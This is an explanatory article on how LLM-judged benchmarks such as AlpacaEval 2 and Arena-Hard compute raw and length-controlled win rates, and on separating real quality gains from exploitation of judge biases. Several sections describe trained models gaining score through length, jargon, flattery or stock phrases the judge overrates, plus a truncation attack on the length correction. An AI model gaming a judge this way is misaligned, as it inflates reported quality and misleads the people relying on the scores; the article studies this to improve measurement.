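# Real improvement or gaming of the judge: what raw and length-controlled win rates can show

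## How benchmarks score responses with a judge model

An instruction-following benchmark consists of a fixed set of prompts and a procedure for scoring a language model's responses. In several widely used benchmarks, a second language model, the judge, does the scoring. For each prompt, the judge compares the evaluated model's response with one from a fixed baseline model and outputs a preference between them. The average of these preferences over all prompts is the evaluated model's win rate. Judges tend to favour longer responses, so developers usually publish both the raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's responses were as long as the baseline's. A rise in both figures after a round of training is weaker evidence of better responses than it appears, though developers often treat it as proof.

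Judge models came into use because open-ended instructions have no answer key. A program that marks multiple-choice exams by comparing letters can't mark a response to "How did US states get their names?", a prompt from the benchmark AlpacaEval, because a good response could go state by state, group the names by language, or cover a few well-chosen cases. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that comparing responses with reference answers is also difficult here, since it is hard to collect references varied enough to cover every kind of good response.

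People can compare responses, but a judge model is faster and cheaper. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 comparisons by crowd workers cost $300 and take about ten hours, while an early GPT-4 judge made the same number for under $14 in less than half an hour. That judge matched the majority view of a small panel of crowd workers 69.2 percent of the time, while a single crowd worker matched the rest of the panel 65.7 percent of the time. Neither figure is high, because people often disagree about which of two responses is better, and this limits how well any judge can do on this measure.

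### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2, in use since January 2024, consists of 805 instructions from five older collections. Most are short. The mean length is 165 characters and the longest prompt is just under 2,000, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks.

For the question about the states, the evaluated model writes a new response, while the baseline's response is already stored in a file. The baseline is gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A program pastes the instruction and both responses into a longer prompt. It gives the responses neutral labels and puts them in random order, because judges tend to prefer whichever response comes first. The random draw depends on the instruction, so the order for a given instruction is the same for every model tested.

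The judge, which is GPT-4 Turbo again, then outputs a single token, the label of the better response. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, and the program uses the probabilities of the two labels to score the comparison. After undoing the shuffle, it has a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's response.

A single token doesn't explain the judge's choice, but AlpacaEval also offers a variant of the judge that writes a short explanation first. The documentation includes this variant's output for the states question, on which an earlier GPT-4 lost outright to the baseline, with a preference of 0. The explanation cites the baseline's greater detail and wider range of examples, which are matters of content, and its "bold headings for each category", which are a matter of formatting. The score doesn't show which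 of these decided the result.

The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the prompts, times 100:

raw win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here N is 805, and each p is the judge's probability that the evaluated model's response is better. A made-up benchmark of three prompts shows how the formula behaves.

| Prompt | Position of the evaluated model's response | Judge's probability for the response in first position | Probability for the evaluated model |
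|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a tax form | first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Write a short poem | second | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Repair a line of code | first | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last column averages 0.55, so the raw win rate is 55 percent. The judge preferred the evaluated model on only one of the three prompts, but that confident win outweighed two narrow losses. Because the win rate averages these scores, it can also change without any verdict changing sides. If a new version of the model raises the poem's score from 0.35 to 0.45, the win rate rises by 3.3 points even though the baseline still wins that prompt.

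A model that gives the same responses as the baseline scores exactly 50 percent, since the program counts each identical response as half a win. Most models scored far below that when the benchmark was new. On the leaderboard of March 2024, which Dubois and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3 Opus had a raw win rate of 29.0 percent and the small open model Falcon-7B-Instruct had 2.1 percent. The documentation recommends the procedure as a quick stand-in for human evaluation of simple tasks during development, and advises against using it to decide whether to release a model.

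### Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard

These benchmarks usually try to approximate the human evaluation on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. The gap between two ratings corresponds to an expected win rate, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a silver standard. It was the largest public human evaluation when they wrote, but they acknowledge that its users may focus on surface features and miss things that are harder to check, such as factual errors. It's also far too expensive for a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model in a week. Researchers therefore validate cheaper benchmarks by measuring how closely their rankings match the Arena's ranking of the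 same models. For the raw win rate of AlpacaEval 2, the rank correlation over 38 models was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order.

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from the same website. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded the low-scoring prompts and drew two from each of 250 remaining topics, which gave them 500 prompts, mostly technical problems. The baseline is an older model, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own solution to the problem, then rates the two responses on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It does this twice per prompt, with the order of the responses swapped, for 1,000 judgments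 per model at a cost of about $20. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired contests, converts the judgments into scores. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a third-party summary of the project, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts.

### Who uses these benchmarks in 2026, and with which judge

Most of the disputed gains come from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make it more likely to write the preferred kind. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on these pairs, without the separate reward model that the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs.

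The two win rates now appear mainly in papers on such training methods. Ayyagari (2026) chose AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for a study of judges, *Pinned and Still Unstable*, because published work of this kind uses them so often. The official AlpacaEval leaderboard seems to be inactive. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the software company Klu, dates the leaderboard's last update to December 2024, which would leave out every frontier model released since. The papers mostly train small open models. A typical results table, in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), lists ten training methods applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each with a length-controlled win rate, a raw win rate and an average response length. The raw rates range from 31.6 to 47.5 percent.

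That table names gpt-4-1106-preview as the judge, but the model is no longer available through OpenAI's public interface, so nobody can repeat the measurement there. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the model's shutdown date as 26 March 2026 in one table and 23 October 2026 in another. Both dates have passed, and a user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that access ended in March. OpenAI also shut down GPT-4-0314, the Arena-Hard baseline, on 26 March. Losing a baseline does little harm because its responses to the benchmark's prompts are saved in files, but a judge has to read each new response, so saved files can't replace it. In July 2026, the EvalScope documentation still gave gpt-4-1106-preview as its default judge.

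Researchers have each chosen their own replacement, and many have also changed other parts of the procedure. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) keeps the 805 prompts but uses GPT-4o as the judge, the teacher in training and one of the opponents. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini as judge, instructed not to prefer a response merely for its length, and compares each model with its own version from before the training. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) returns to text-davinci-003, the much weaker baseline of the first AlpacaEval, and uses GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 as independent judges. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude models. *PLC-DPO* (2026) scores only the first 200 prompts to save money. On Arena-Hard version 2, GPT-4.1 is a common choice of judge. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*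 (2026) uses it and checks the results with a second judge.

All of these papers can compare models within their own tables, but *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* warns against comparing across tables. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can change a score by having three judges score the same five models against the same baseline. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but Mistral Large scored 32.7 percent with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2 percent with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5 percent with Mistral Large itself. The 17-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is larger than most of the improvements that training papers report.

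Rankings can also change between benchmarks. *LSC-DPO* (2026) scored a set of models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as judge. Another group had trained these models with various preference-optimisation methods and released them in 2024. All of them scored below the model they had started from, although the same methods had shown gains on AlpacaEval 2. Both the prompts and the judge differ between the two benchmarks, so the comparison can't show which is responsible, but it makes the earlier gains look less secure. OpenAI has also scheduled the newer judges GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their mini versions, for shutdown on 14 January 2027.

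### Two win rates that rise together

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) gives an ordinary example of the claim at issue. Sun trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with plain DPO, and then with a modified version that also penalises the response the original model would have given by default. The two versions compared as follows on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length |
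|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.49 | 41.84 | 1,909 |
| DPO with the penalty | 47.57 | 46.35 | 2,057 |

The raw win rate is 8.1 points higher and the length-controlled rate 4.5 points higher, while the responses are about 8 percent longer. Sun concedes that the extra length may account for part of the raw gain and therefore treats the length-controlled figure as the main result. The usual interpretation is that the new responses must be better, because a gain remains after the correction for length.

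The second model's responses may be better, but both win rates come from one set of verdicts by one judge, and the length-controlled rate adjusts those verdicts only for length. If the penalty also taught the model to use more headings or a more confident tone, and the judge favors either, both rates would still rise. Someone deciding whether to adopt the method wants to know whether the second model would have better served the people who wrote those 805 instructions, but none of them scored the responses.

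## What separates better responses from exploitation of the judge

Response quality is how well a response serves the person who gave the instruction. Exploitation is a rise in the score that comes from a feature the judge rewards more than its value to that person justifies.

A rise in win rate can be partly better quality and partly exploitation. Suppose training teaches a model to open every response with a short summary, and the judge then prefers its responses 6 points more often than before. If the people who wrote the prompts, with enough time to check the responses, would prefer them 4 points more often, then 4 points of the rise are better quality and 2 are exploitation. If the summaries only got in these people's way, all 6 points would be exploitation. The benchmark measures only the total rise, so separating the two parts requires another measurement.

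### Cheating, test prompts and random error

A model can come to exploit a judge without anyone intending it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) trace how this can begin with honest ratings. They examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had picked it 54.4 percent of the time, slightly more than chance. Reward models trained on this dataset favored jargon far more than people did. On test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, their choices differed from those of the majority of human raters more than half the time. A developer who trains a model to score well with such a reward model will get jargon without asking for it, and if the benchmark's judge also favors jargon, the model's benchmark score will rise.

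Training on the test prompts is a different problem. A developer could collect excellent responses to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and train a model on them. The model would then answer those prompts very well, and the judge would be right to prefer its answers. The score would mislead only because the model does worse on prompts it hasn't seen. Testing on new prompts would reveal this, but not a judge's bias toward jargon, which carries over to new prompts too.

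Judges also make errors that favour no particular kind of response. They overrate a model on some prompts and underrate it on others, and these errors mostly cancel over many prompts. If the errors on the 805 prompts are independent, they add a standard error of at most 1.8 points to the win rate. A bias toward jargon shifts the score in the same direction every time, so adding prompts makes the score more precise but leaves it inflated.

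### Caveats, repetition, lists and detail

Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared judges with users in an experiment on five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite a response to amplify the feature, then rewrite the result back, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. They counted how often a reward model or judge preferred the amplified version, and how often the majority of three people did. If the judge's rate is higher, a model can gain points from the feature that its users wouldn't give it.

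The researchers also counted the pairs on which the model and people disagreed. A judge and a human panel could each prefer the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs and still disagree on as many as 80 of them. That would make the judge a poor guide to any single response, but the disagreements would cancel in an average such as the win rate. The human ratings have limits too, because the raters were mostly crowd workers who spent a few minutes on a pair and could easily miss a factual error.

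Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen and paracetamol can be taken together. One response says yes. A longer one says yes and adds that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor first. If the judge prefers the longer response for its caveat, its higher score reflects better quality, even though it is also longer. Judges usually get such cases right. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), every judge preferred complete responses to truncated copies, with accuracies between 88 and 100 percent.

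Repetition is the opposite case. The benchmark *BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges by appending repeated sentences to a response, which makes it longer and strictly worse. A judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length alone. Judges differ in how often they fail this way. When *Judging the Judges* expanded responses with filler, three of the judges leaned clearly towards the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for length in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts. However, it used a single set of judging instructions and one measure of length, and it cautions against generalising.

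Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested several kinds of padding on their company's own scoring system, which uses language models to mark students' short answers about dilemmas at work or in a group project on a scale from 1 to 5. It marks one answer at a time, so the results may not carry over to a judge that compares two. Pasting a second copy of the answer below the first lowered the average mark from 3.11 to 2.82, so a student who tried it would have been cheating without exploiting the system. On an older scoring system, the same trick had raised marks by almost a full point on a six-point scale. Restating the question's scenario made the answers 77 percent longer but did not change the marks. However, adding one twelve-word stock sentence, a promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", raised the average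 to 3.28. The effect is small, but it looks like exploitation, since a student can memorise the sentence without learning anything about handling conflict.

A list is harder to classify as improvement or exploitation. Recasting three sentences about the benefits of exercise as three numbered points adds no information, but if it makes the response easier to use, it serves the reader better. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models preferred the list version about as often as people did, and the two disagreed on only about 15 percent of pairs. A list would be a poor choice for a condolence letter, though, and a judge that rewarded it there would be open to exploitation. The judge models differed more from people on flattery, preferring responses that flattered the user in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people preferred them in about half.

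Finally, a developer can tell a model to "answer with as much detail as possible", an instruction Dubois and colleagues used to test how easily a raw win rate moves. The model knows no more than before, but some of its responses may improve. A user who asks how the US states got their names may be glad if the response covers ten more states, while someone who asks for the capital of France has no use for a history of Paris. Only the part of the rise in the score that exceeds the value of the added detail to users is therefore exploitation. Even if every added sentence is useful, a developer would be wrong to credit the whole rise to a new training method, because the instruction produced it.

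### A reward for length alone

The suspicion that gains in helpfulness are mostly gains in length is older than the length-controlled win rate. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested it on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, a reward model learns from pairs of responses which one people prefer, and the language model then trains to earn a high reward. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from the model it started as. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that knows nothing about content:

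reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length. A response of L tokens gets the full reward of 1, and a response half that long gets 0.5, regardless of its content.

They ran both versions on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with three sets of training data. WebGPT contains general questions with human preferences, Stack contains technical questions with preferences taken from upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with preferences generated by a model. As a control, they had the starting model write eight responses to each prompt and kept the longest. A panel of OpenAI models, standing in for human raters, compared each result with the starting model's ordinary responses. The table gives the win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

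| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

On WebGPT, the length-only reward reproduced 6 of the 8 points gained with the learned reward, which had taken thousands of preference labels to build. On the other two sets, the length-only reward reproduced the whole gain.

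The control in the last row suggests that the gains were not empty. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly to the starting model, while length-only training produced shorter responses, averaging 118 tokens, that won 56 percent of the time. The same thing happened on RLCD. So the panel wasn't simply favoring longer responses, and training for length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving far from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to lengthen its responses by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53 and 51 percent, although the responses were even longer.

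Their sample responses from the ordinary training show both kinds of change. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options at length. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sensible sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a long paragraph concluding that not rolling out is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Both responses became much longer, but only the one about the magnet clearly improved.

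Singhal and colleagues also compared the learned reward before and after training among responses of similar length, grouped in bands of 20 tokens. Only 2 percent of the rise in reward remained within the bands on WebGPT, compared with 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. These figures measure changes in the reward model's scores, so they provide little evidence of value to users. The researchers acknowledge that the win rates have a related weakness, because the simulated panel may itself favour longer responses. The experiment established that a reward for length can produce most of the improvement measured by such a panel, but left open whether users would have agreed with the panel.

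### Lawyers and the longer draft

People, including experts, respond to length too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 tasks from legal practice, such as summarising a credit agreement or preparing questions for a client interview. The prompt for each response specified intermediate, good or excellent quality on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. Practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then compared the responses in pairs and chose the one with the higher specified quality 66.9 percent of the time.

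The response with the higher setting was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs, and an excellent response was typically twice as long as an intermediate one, so the lawyers might have been choosing better analysis or just greater length. Sorting the pairs by difference in length didn't settle which. The lawyers chose the stronger response in 64.0 percent of the pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7 percent of those with the largest, but the rates could be this close if the lawyers noticed which response was longer and paid little attention to how much longer it was.

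Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent response and had the same model write the weaker one again, with the same settings and a request for more words. The target length was

T = 2 × w_E − w_B

where w_E is the length of the excellent response and w_B the original length of the weaker one. If the excellent response has 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target is 1,400, so the weaker response goes from 400 words shorter to 400 words longer. The researchers accepted a new version if it came within 5 percent of the target and was longer than the excellent response. Twelve of the lawyers then returned and judged 300 pairs they had judged before, now with the long version in place of the original weaker response.

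| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent response preferred, before | After | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

With the lengths reversed, the lawyers preferred the supposedly weaker response in more than half of the pairs.

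To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model. The excellent response's win rate starts from an even 50 percent. Length adds L points when the excellent response is the longer one and takes away L points when it's the shorter one. Everything else about the response adds Q points in both cases:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

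Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 points. Adding them gives 100 + 2Q = 114, so Q is 7.0 points. About two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length, and at equal lengths the excellent response should win 57 percent of the time.

The estimates are rough. The 95 percent interval is 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 points for Q. An estimated 34 percent of the advantage remains without length, with an interval of about 6 to 57 percent. These intervals may be too narrow because they don't account for similarities between judgments on the same task.

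A larger problem is that the equations assume the rewriting changed only length. A model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may add padding, but it may also cover a risk it had left out. Suppose the longer versions were better by enough to lower the excellent response's win rate by 6 points. The second equation then becomes 50 + Q − 6 − L = 43.7, and the same two win rates give an L of 10.3 and a Q of 10.0. If the padding made the longer versions worse, the original equations would underestimate L instead of overestimating it.

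Yang and colleagues warn that their calculation doesn't separate length bias from substance, both for this reason and because longer responses may contain more useful analysis. Completeness was one of the six dimensions they used to define quality. If a lawyer prefers a memo because it covers two more clauses, the equations attribute that preference to L because the extra coverage takes up space, even though the client would consider the memo better work.

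The experiment also suggests that human preferences are an imperfect standard, since a judge that matched the lawyers exactly would share any bias they have toward long documents. Yang and colleagues tried to predict choices from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings and list items. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 as judge and 0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

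### Why "caused by length" doesn't mean "not real quality"

Showing that length caused a gain doesn't show that the gain wasn't real, though the two claims are often treated as the same. Length caused a gain if the score would have been lower with shorter responses. Whether the gain was real depends on what the user would have lost if the responses had been shorter. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper by the data company DatologyAI that cites both Singhal and colleagues and the length-controlled win rate, misses this distinction when it treats a model's drop under length control as a measure of how far its score was "riding length rather than quality".

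The effect of lengthening a response depends on what is added. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) lengthened real responses with irrelevant text, repetition, or new and relevant material. The automatic measure it tested barely changed with the irrelevant or repeated text but rose much more with the new material. Some researchers attribute the higher win rates of long responses mainly to the extra information in them, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026).

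A gain that has nothing to do with length can still be exploitation, as the twelve-word sentence in the students' answers suggests. A gain from a more confident tone in Sun's second model would also be exploitation, unless the model was right more often too.

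## How the length-controlled win rate is computed

The length-controlled win rate estimates how the judge would have scored the model's responses if they had been as long as the baseline's. A developer could have the model rewrite every response to the baseline's length and have the judge score them again, but rewriting changes more than length. Dubois and colleagues instead use the verdicts the judge has already given. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference partly from the difference in length, then calculate its prediction for a difference of zero.

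### The regression

A logistic regression adds up several terms and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives 50 percent, a total of 1 gives 73 percent and a total of −1 gives 27 percent. For the response to prompt x, the regression predicts that the judge prefers the evaluated model m to the baseline b with probability

q = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

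| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| θ_m − θ_b | the model's general advantage over the baseline | one per model |
| d | length of the model's response minus length of the baseline's | one per model and prompt |
| s | standard deviation of d over the prompts | one per model |
| φ | length sensitivity, how strongly the preference follows the difference in length | one per model |
| γ_x | how hard prompt x is for the baseline | one per prompt, the same for all models |
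| ψ_m − ψ_b | how strongly the model's results follow that difficulty | one per model |

The middle term represents the effect of length. Dividing d by s measures the length difference relative to its usual size for that model. The term then applies tanh, which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the first few hundred extra characters change the term a lot and the next few thousand barely change it. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected strongly diminishing returns to length.

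The scaling ignores the absolute lengths of the two responses. For a given model, a 600-character difference counts the same whether the responses are 100 and 700 characters long or 3,000 and 3,600. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, uses a similar adjustment called style control, which also covers formatting. Style control instead divides the length difference by the combined length of the two responses, on the grounds that 500 and 520 tokens are roughly equal while 20 and 40 are not.

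The last term accounts for the baseline being better at some prompts than at others. If the baseline is unusually good at code, γ is low for coding prompts, which lowers most models' chances of winning on them. Leaving the term out wouldn't necessarily bias the estimate of the length effect, but it would leave more variation unexplained and make the regression's estimates less precise.

### How the coefficients are fitted

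Fitting means finding the coefficients whose predictions are closest to the judge's actual probabilities. Cross-entropy measures this closeness and penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily.

Estimating the difficulty values takes data from many models, because a single verdict can't show whether a prompt is hard for the baseline or the evaluated model happened to do well on it. So Dubois and colleagues begin with a joint regression over every model on the leaderboard. In this step they fix ψ_m − ψ_b at one for all models to set the scale, since doubling every γ and halving every ψ would leave the predictions unchanged. They keep only the 805 difficulty values from this regression.

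They then fit each model separately, so that adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. Because the difficulties are already known, only three coefficients remain (θ, φ and ψ), and the model's 805 verdicts are ample for estimating them. The researchers acknowledge that re-estimating the difficulties with each new model would improve those estimates, but they didn't think the improvement was worth constantly revising the leaderboard. The stored values therefore describe how hard the prompts were for the baseline relative to the models of early 2024.

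Because the regression is fit separately for each model, the length sensitivity φ can differ between two models even when the same judge evaluates their responses to the same prompts.

### One prompt by hand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fit for a model gives θ_m − θ_b = −0.40, φ = 0.60 and ψ_m − ψ_b = 0.50, and that the differences in length between its outputs and the baseline's have a standard deviation of 800 characters. On one prompt with γ = 0.60, the model writes 2,600 characters and the baseline writes 2,000.

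- Model term: −0.40
- Length term: 0.60 × tanh(600 / 800) = 0.60 × 0.635 = 0.381
- Difficulty term: 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

The total is 0.281, and logistic(0.281) is 57.0 percent, so the regression predicts that the judge will favour the model's response at its actual length. Setting d to zero corrects for length by removing the length term. The total then falls to −0.10 and the prediction to 47.5 percent, which means the judge would be expected to favour the baseline's response if the two were equally long.

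Changing only the length of the model's response shows how tanh works.

| Difference in length | Length term | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| 600 characters shorter | −0.381 | 38.2% |
| equal | 0 | 47.5% |
| 600 longer | 0.381 | 57.0% |
| 1,600 longer | 0.578 | 61.7% |
| 3,200 longer | 0.600 | 62.2% |

The length-controlled win rate is the average of the equal-length predictions over all prompts:

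length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

This formula doesn't include the judge's verdict on the prompt. If the judge had given the response in the example a probability of 0.90, the prompt would still contribute 47.5 percent. The verdicts affect the win rate only by jointly determining the coefficients. Ayyagari left the length correction out of his study of unstable judges because it changes the aggregate score but no individual verdict.

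The formula keeps two properties of a win rate, so its result can be read as one. A model compared with itself scores exactly 50 percent, because every term is zero, and swapping the model with the baseline turns a score of 40 percent into 60 percent, because every term changes sign. Dubois and colleagues also use the fitted coefficients to predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, including pairs the judge never compared.

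### Length as a mediator

The method treats length as a mediator, although the paper describes it as a confounder in places. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, while a mediator lies on the path between them. Length is a mediator here because the choice of model affects how long the response is, and the length then affects the judge. The model also affects the judge by other routes, such as accuracy, tone and organisation.

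In statistics, the controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediator is held at a chosen value. For example, a revision course might raise exam marks partly because it teaches better methods and partly because students who attend it study longer. The controlled direct effect at ten hours of study is the difference the course would make to marks if everyone studied for ten hours. In AlpacaEval, the mediator is the difference in length, and the chosen value is zero.

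The formula drops the length term but keeps the difficulty term because the model doesn't cause a prompt to be difficult. Difficulty therefore isn't one of the ways the model affects the judge.

"Direct" means only "not through length", so any bias toward headings or a confident tone stays in the score. The correction can also remove some of the credit for a useful caveat. Dubois and colleagues list the premise of equal length as a limitation, calling it a simplifying assumption about what one wants to compare. The regression can estimate the effect of length well only if the model writes some responses that are longer than the baseline's and some that are shorter, a condition called overlap.

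### Concise and verbose prompts

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran six models three times each, once with the ordinary prompts, once with an instruction to answer in as much detail as possible, and once with an instruction to be concise while still giving all the necessary information. They wanted the score to change little across the three runs, because a benchmark should reward content over style and because users read the score as a property of the model, regardless of the instructions it was given.

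| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: verbose | Raw: range | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: verbose | Controlled: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
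| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary responses ran from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, depending on one sentence in the prompt. The controlled rate ran from 41.9 to 51.6. Over all six models, the normalised standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25 to 10 percent. (AlpacaEval's documentation gives slightly different figures, about 21 and 6.)

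The improvement is uneven, though. Mixtral's range shrank from 10.9 points to 0.7, but Claude 2.1's only fell from 15.2 to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. The summary figure looks better than these ranges partly because it measures spread relative to the score, and the correction roughly doubled the weaker models' scores. Even after the correction, asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its score from 25.3 to 30.3, level with the standard GPT-4.

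The controlled scores shouldn't necessarily be flat. A model told to be concise may leave out something the user needed, and its score on a good measure of quality should then fall. The remaining movement could come from real differences in quality or from length bias that the regression missed, and the win rates alone can't separate the two.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena in 2024

Even a score that ignored the responses would be stable under verbosity prompts, so the researchers also checked the new ranking against human votes. Across the same 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

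Arena voters also have a length bias. If they had rewarded length as much as the judge did, removing its effect from the benchmark should have made the two rankings agree less. The rise in agreement therefore suggests that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did, which is the condition for exploitation. The evidence is modest, because a bootstrap test, which recomputes the correlations on many random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the difference, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

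The models that moved most fit the same explanation. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and climbed 20 places. A Mistral model from the company Snorkel, trained with DPO and averaging 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent and lost eight places. Proprietary models generally gained, and open models trained on preferences fell the most. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the length bias, since their developers were the most likely to be tuning against AlpacaEval. The same pattern could also have arisen if developers never looked at AlpacaEval but trained on preference data that favoured long responses.

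### Truncated responses

Correcting for length gives a developer something new to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues attacked their own method by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of responses was nearly useless, with a raw win rate of 3.7 percent.

In these data the model loses whenever its response is much shorter than the baseline's and wins when the lengths match. A regression without safeguards attributes the losses to length and gives φ a large value. Setting the length difference to zero then removes the apparent cause of the losses, and the predicted win rate jumps to 25.9 percent.

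As a safeguard, the regression penalises large values of φ (regularisation), so it explains poor results through the model term first and leaves only the remainder to length. The penalty hardly changed the scores of ordinary models but lowered the score of the truncated responses to 12.2 percent. That is still more than three times the raw rate, so the penalty weakens the attack without stopping it. The score alone would not reveal the trick, which is obvious to anyone who reads the truncated responses.

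### Two simpler corrections

Others had already proposed simpler corrections for length. One of these, the length-balanced win rate, splits the prompts by whether the model's response is longer or shorter than the baseline's, computes a win rate for each group, and averages the two. If a model wins 60 percent of the 600 prompts where its response is longer and 30 percent of the 205 where it is shorter, its raw win rate is 52.4 percent and its length-balanced win rate is 45 percent.

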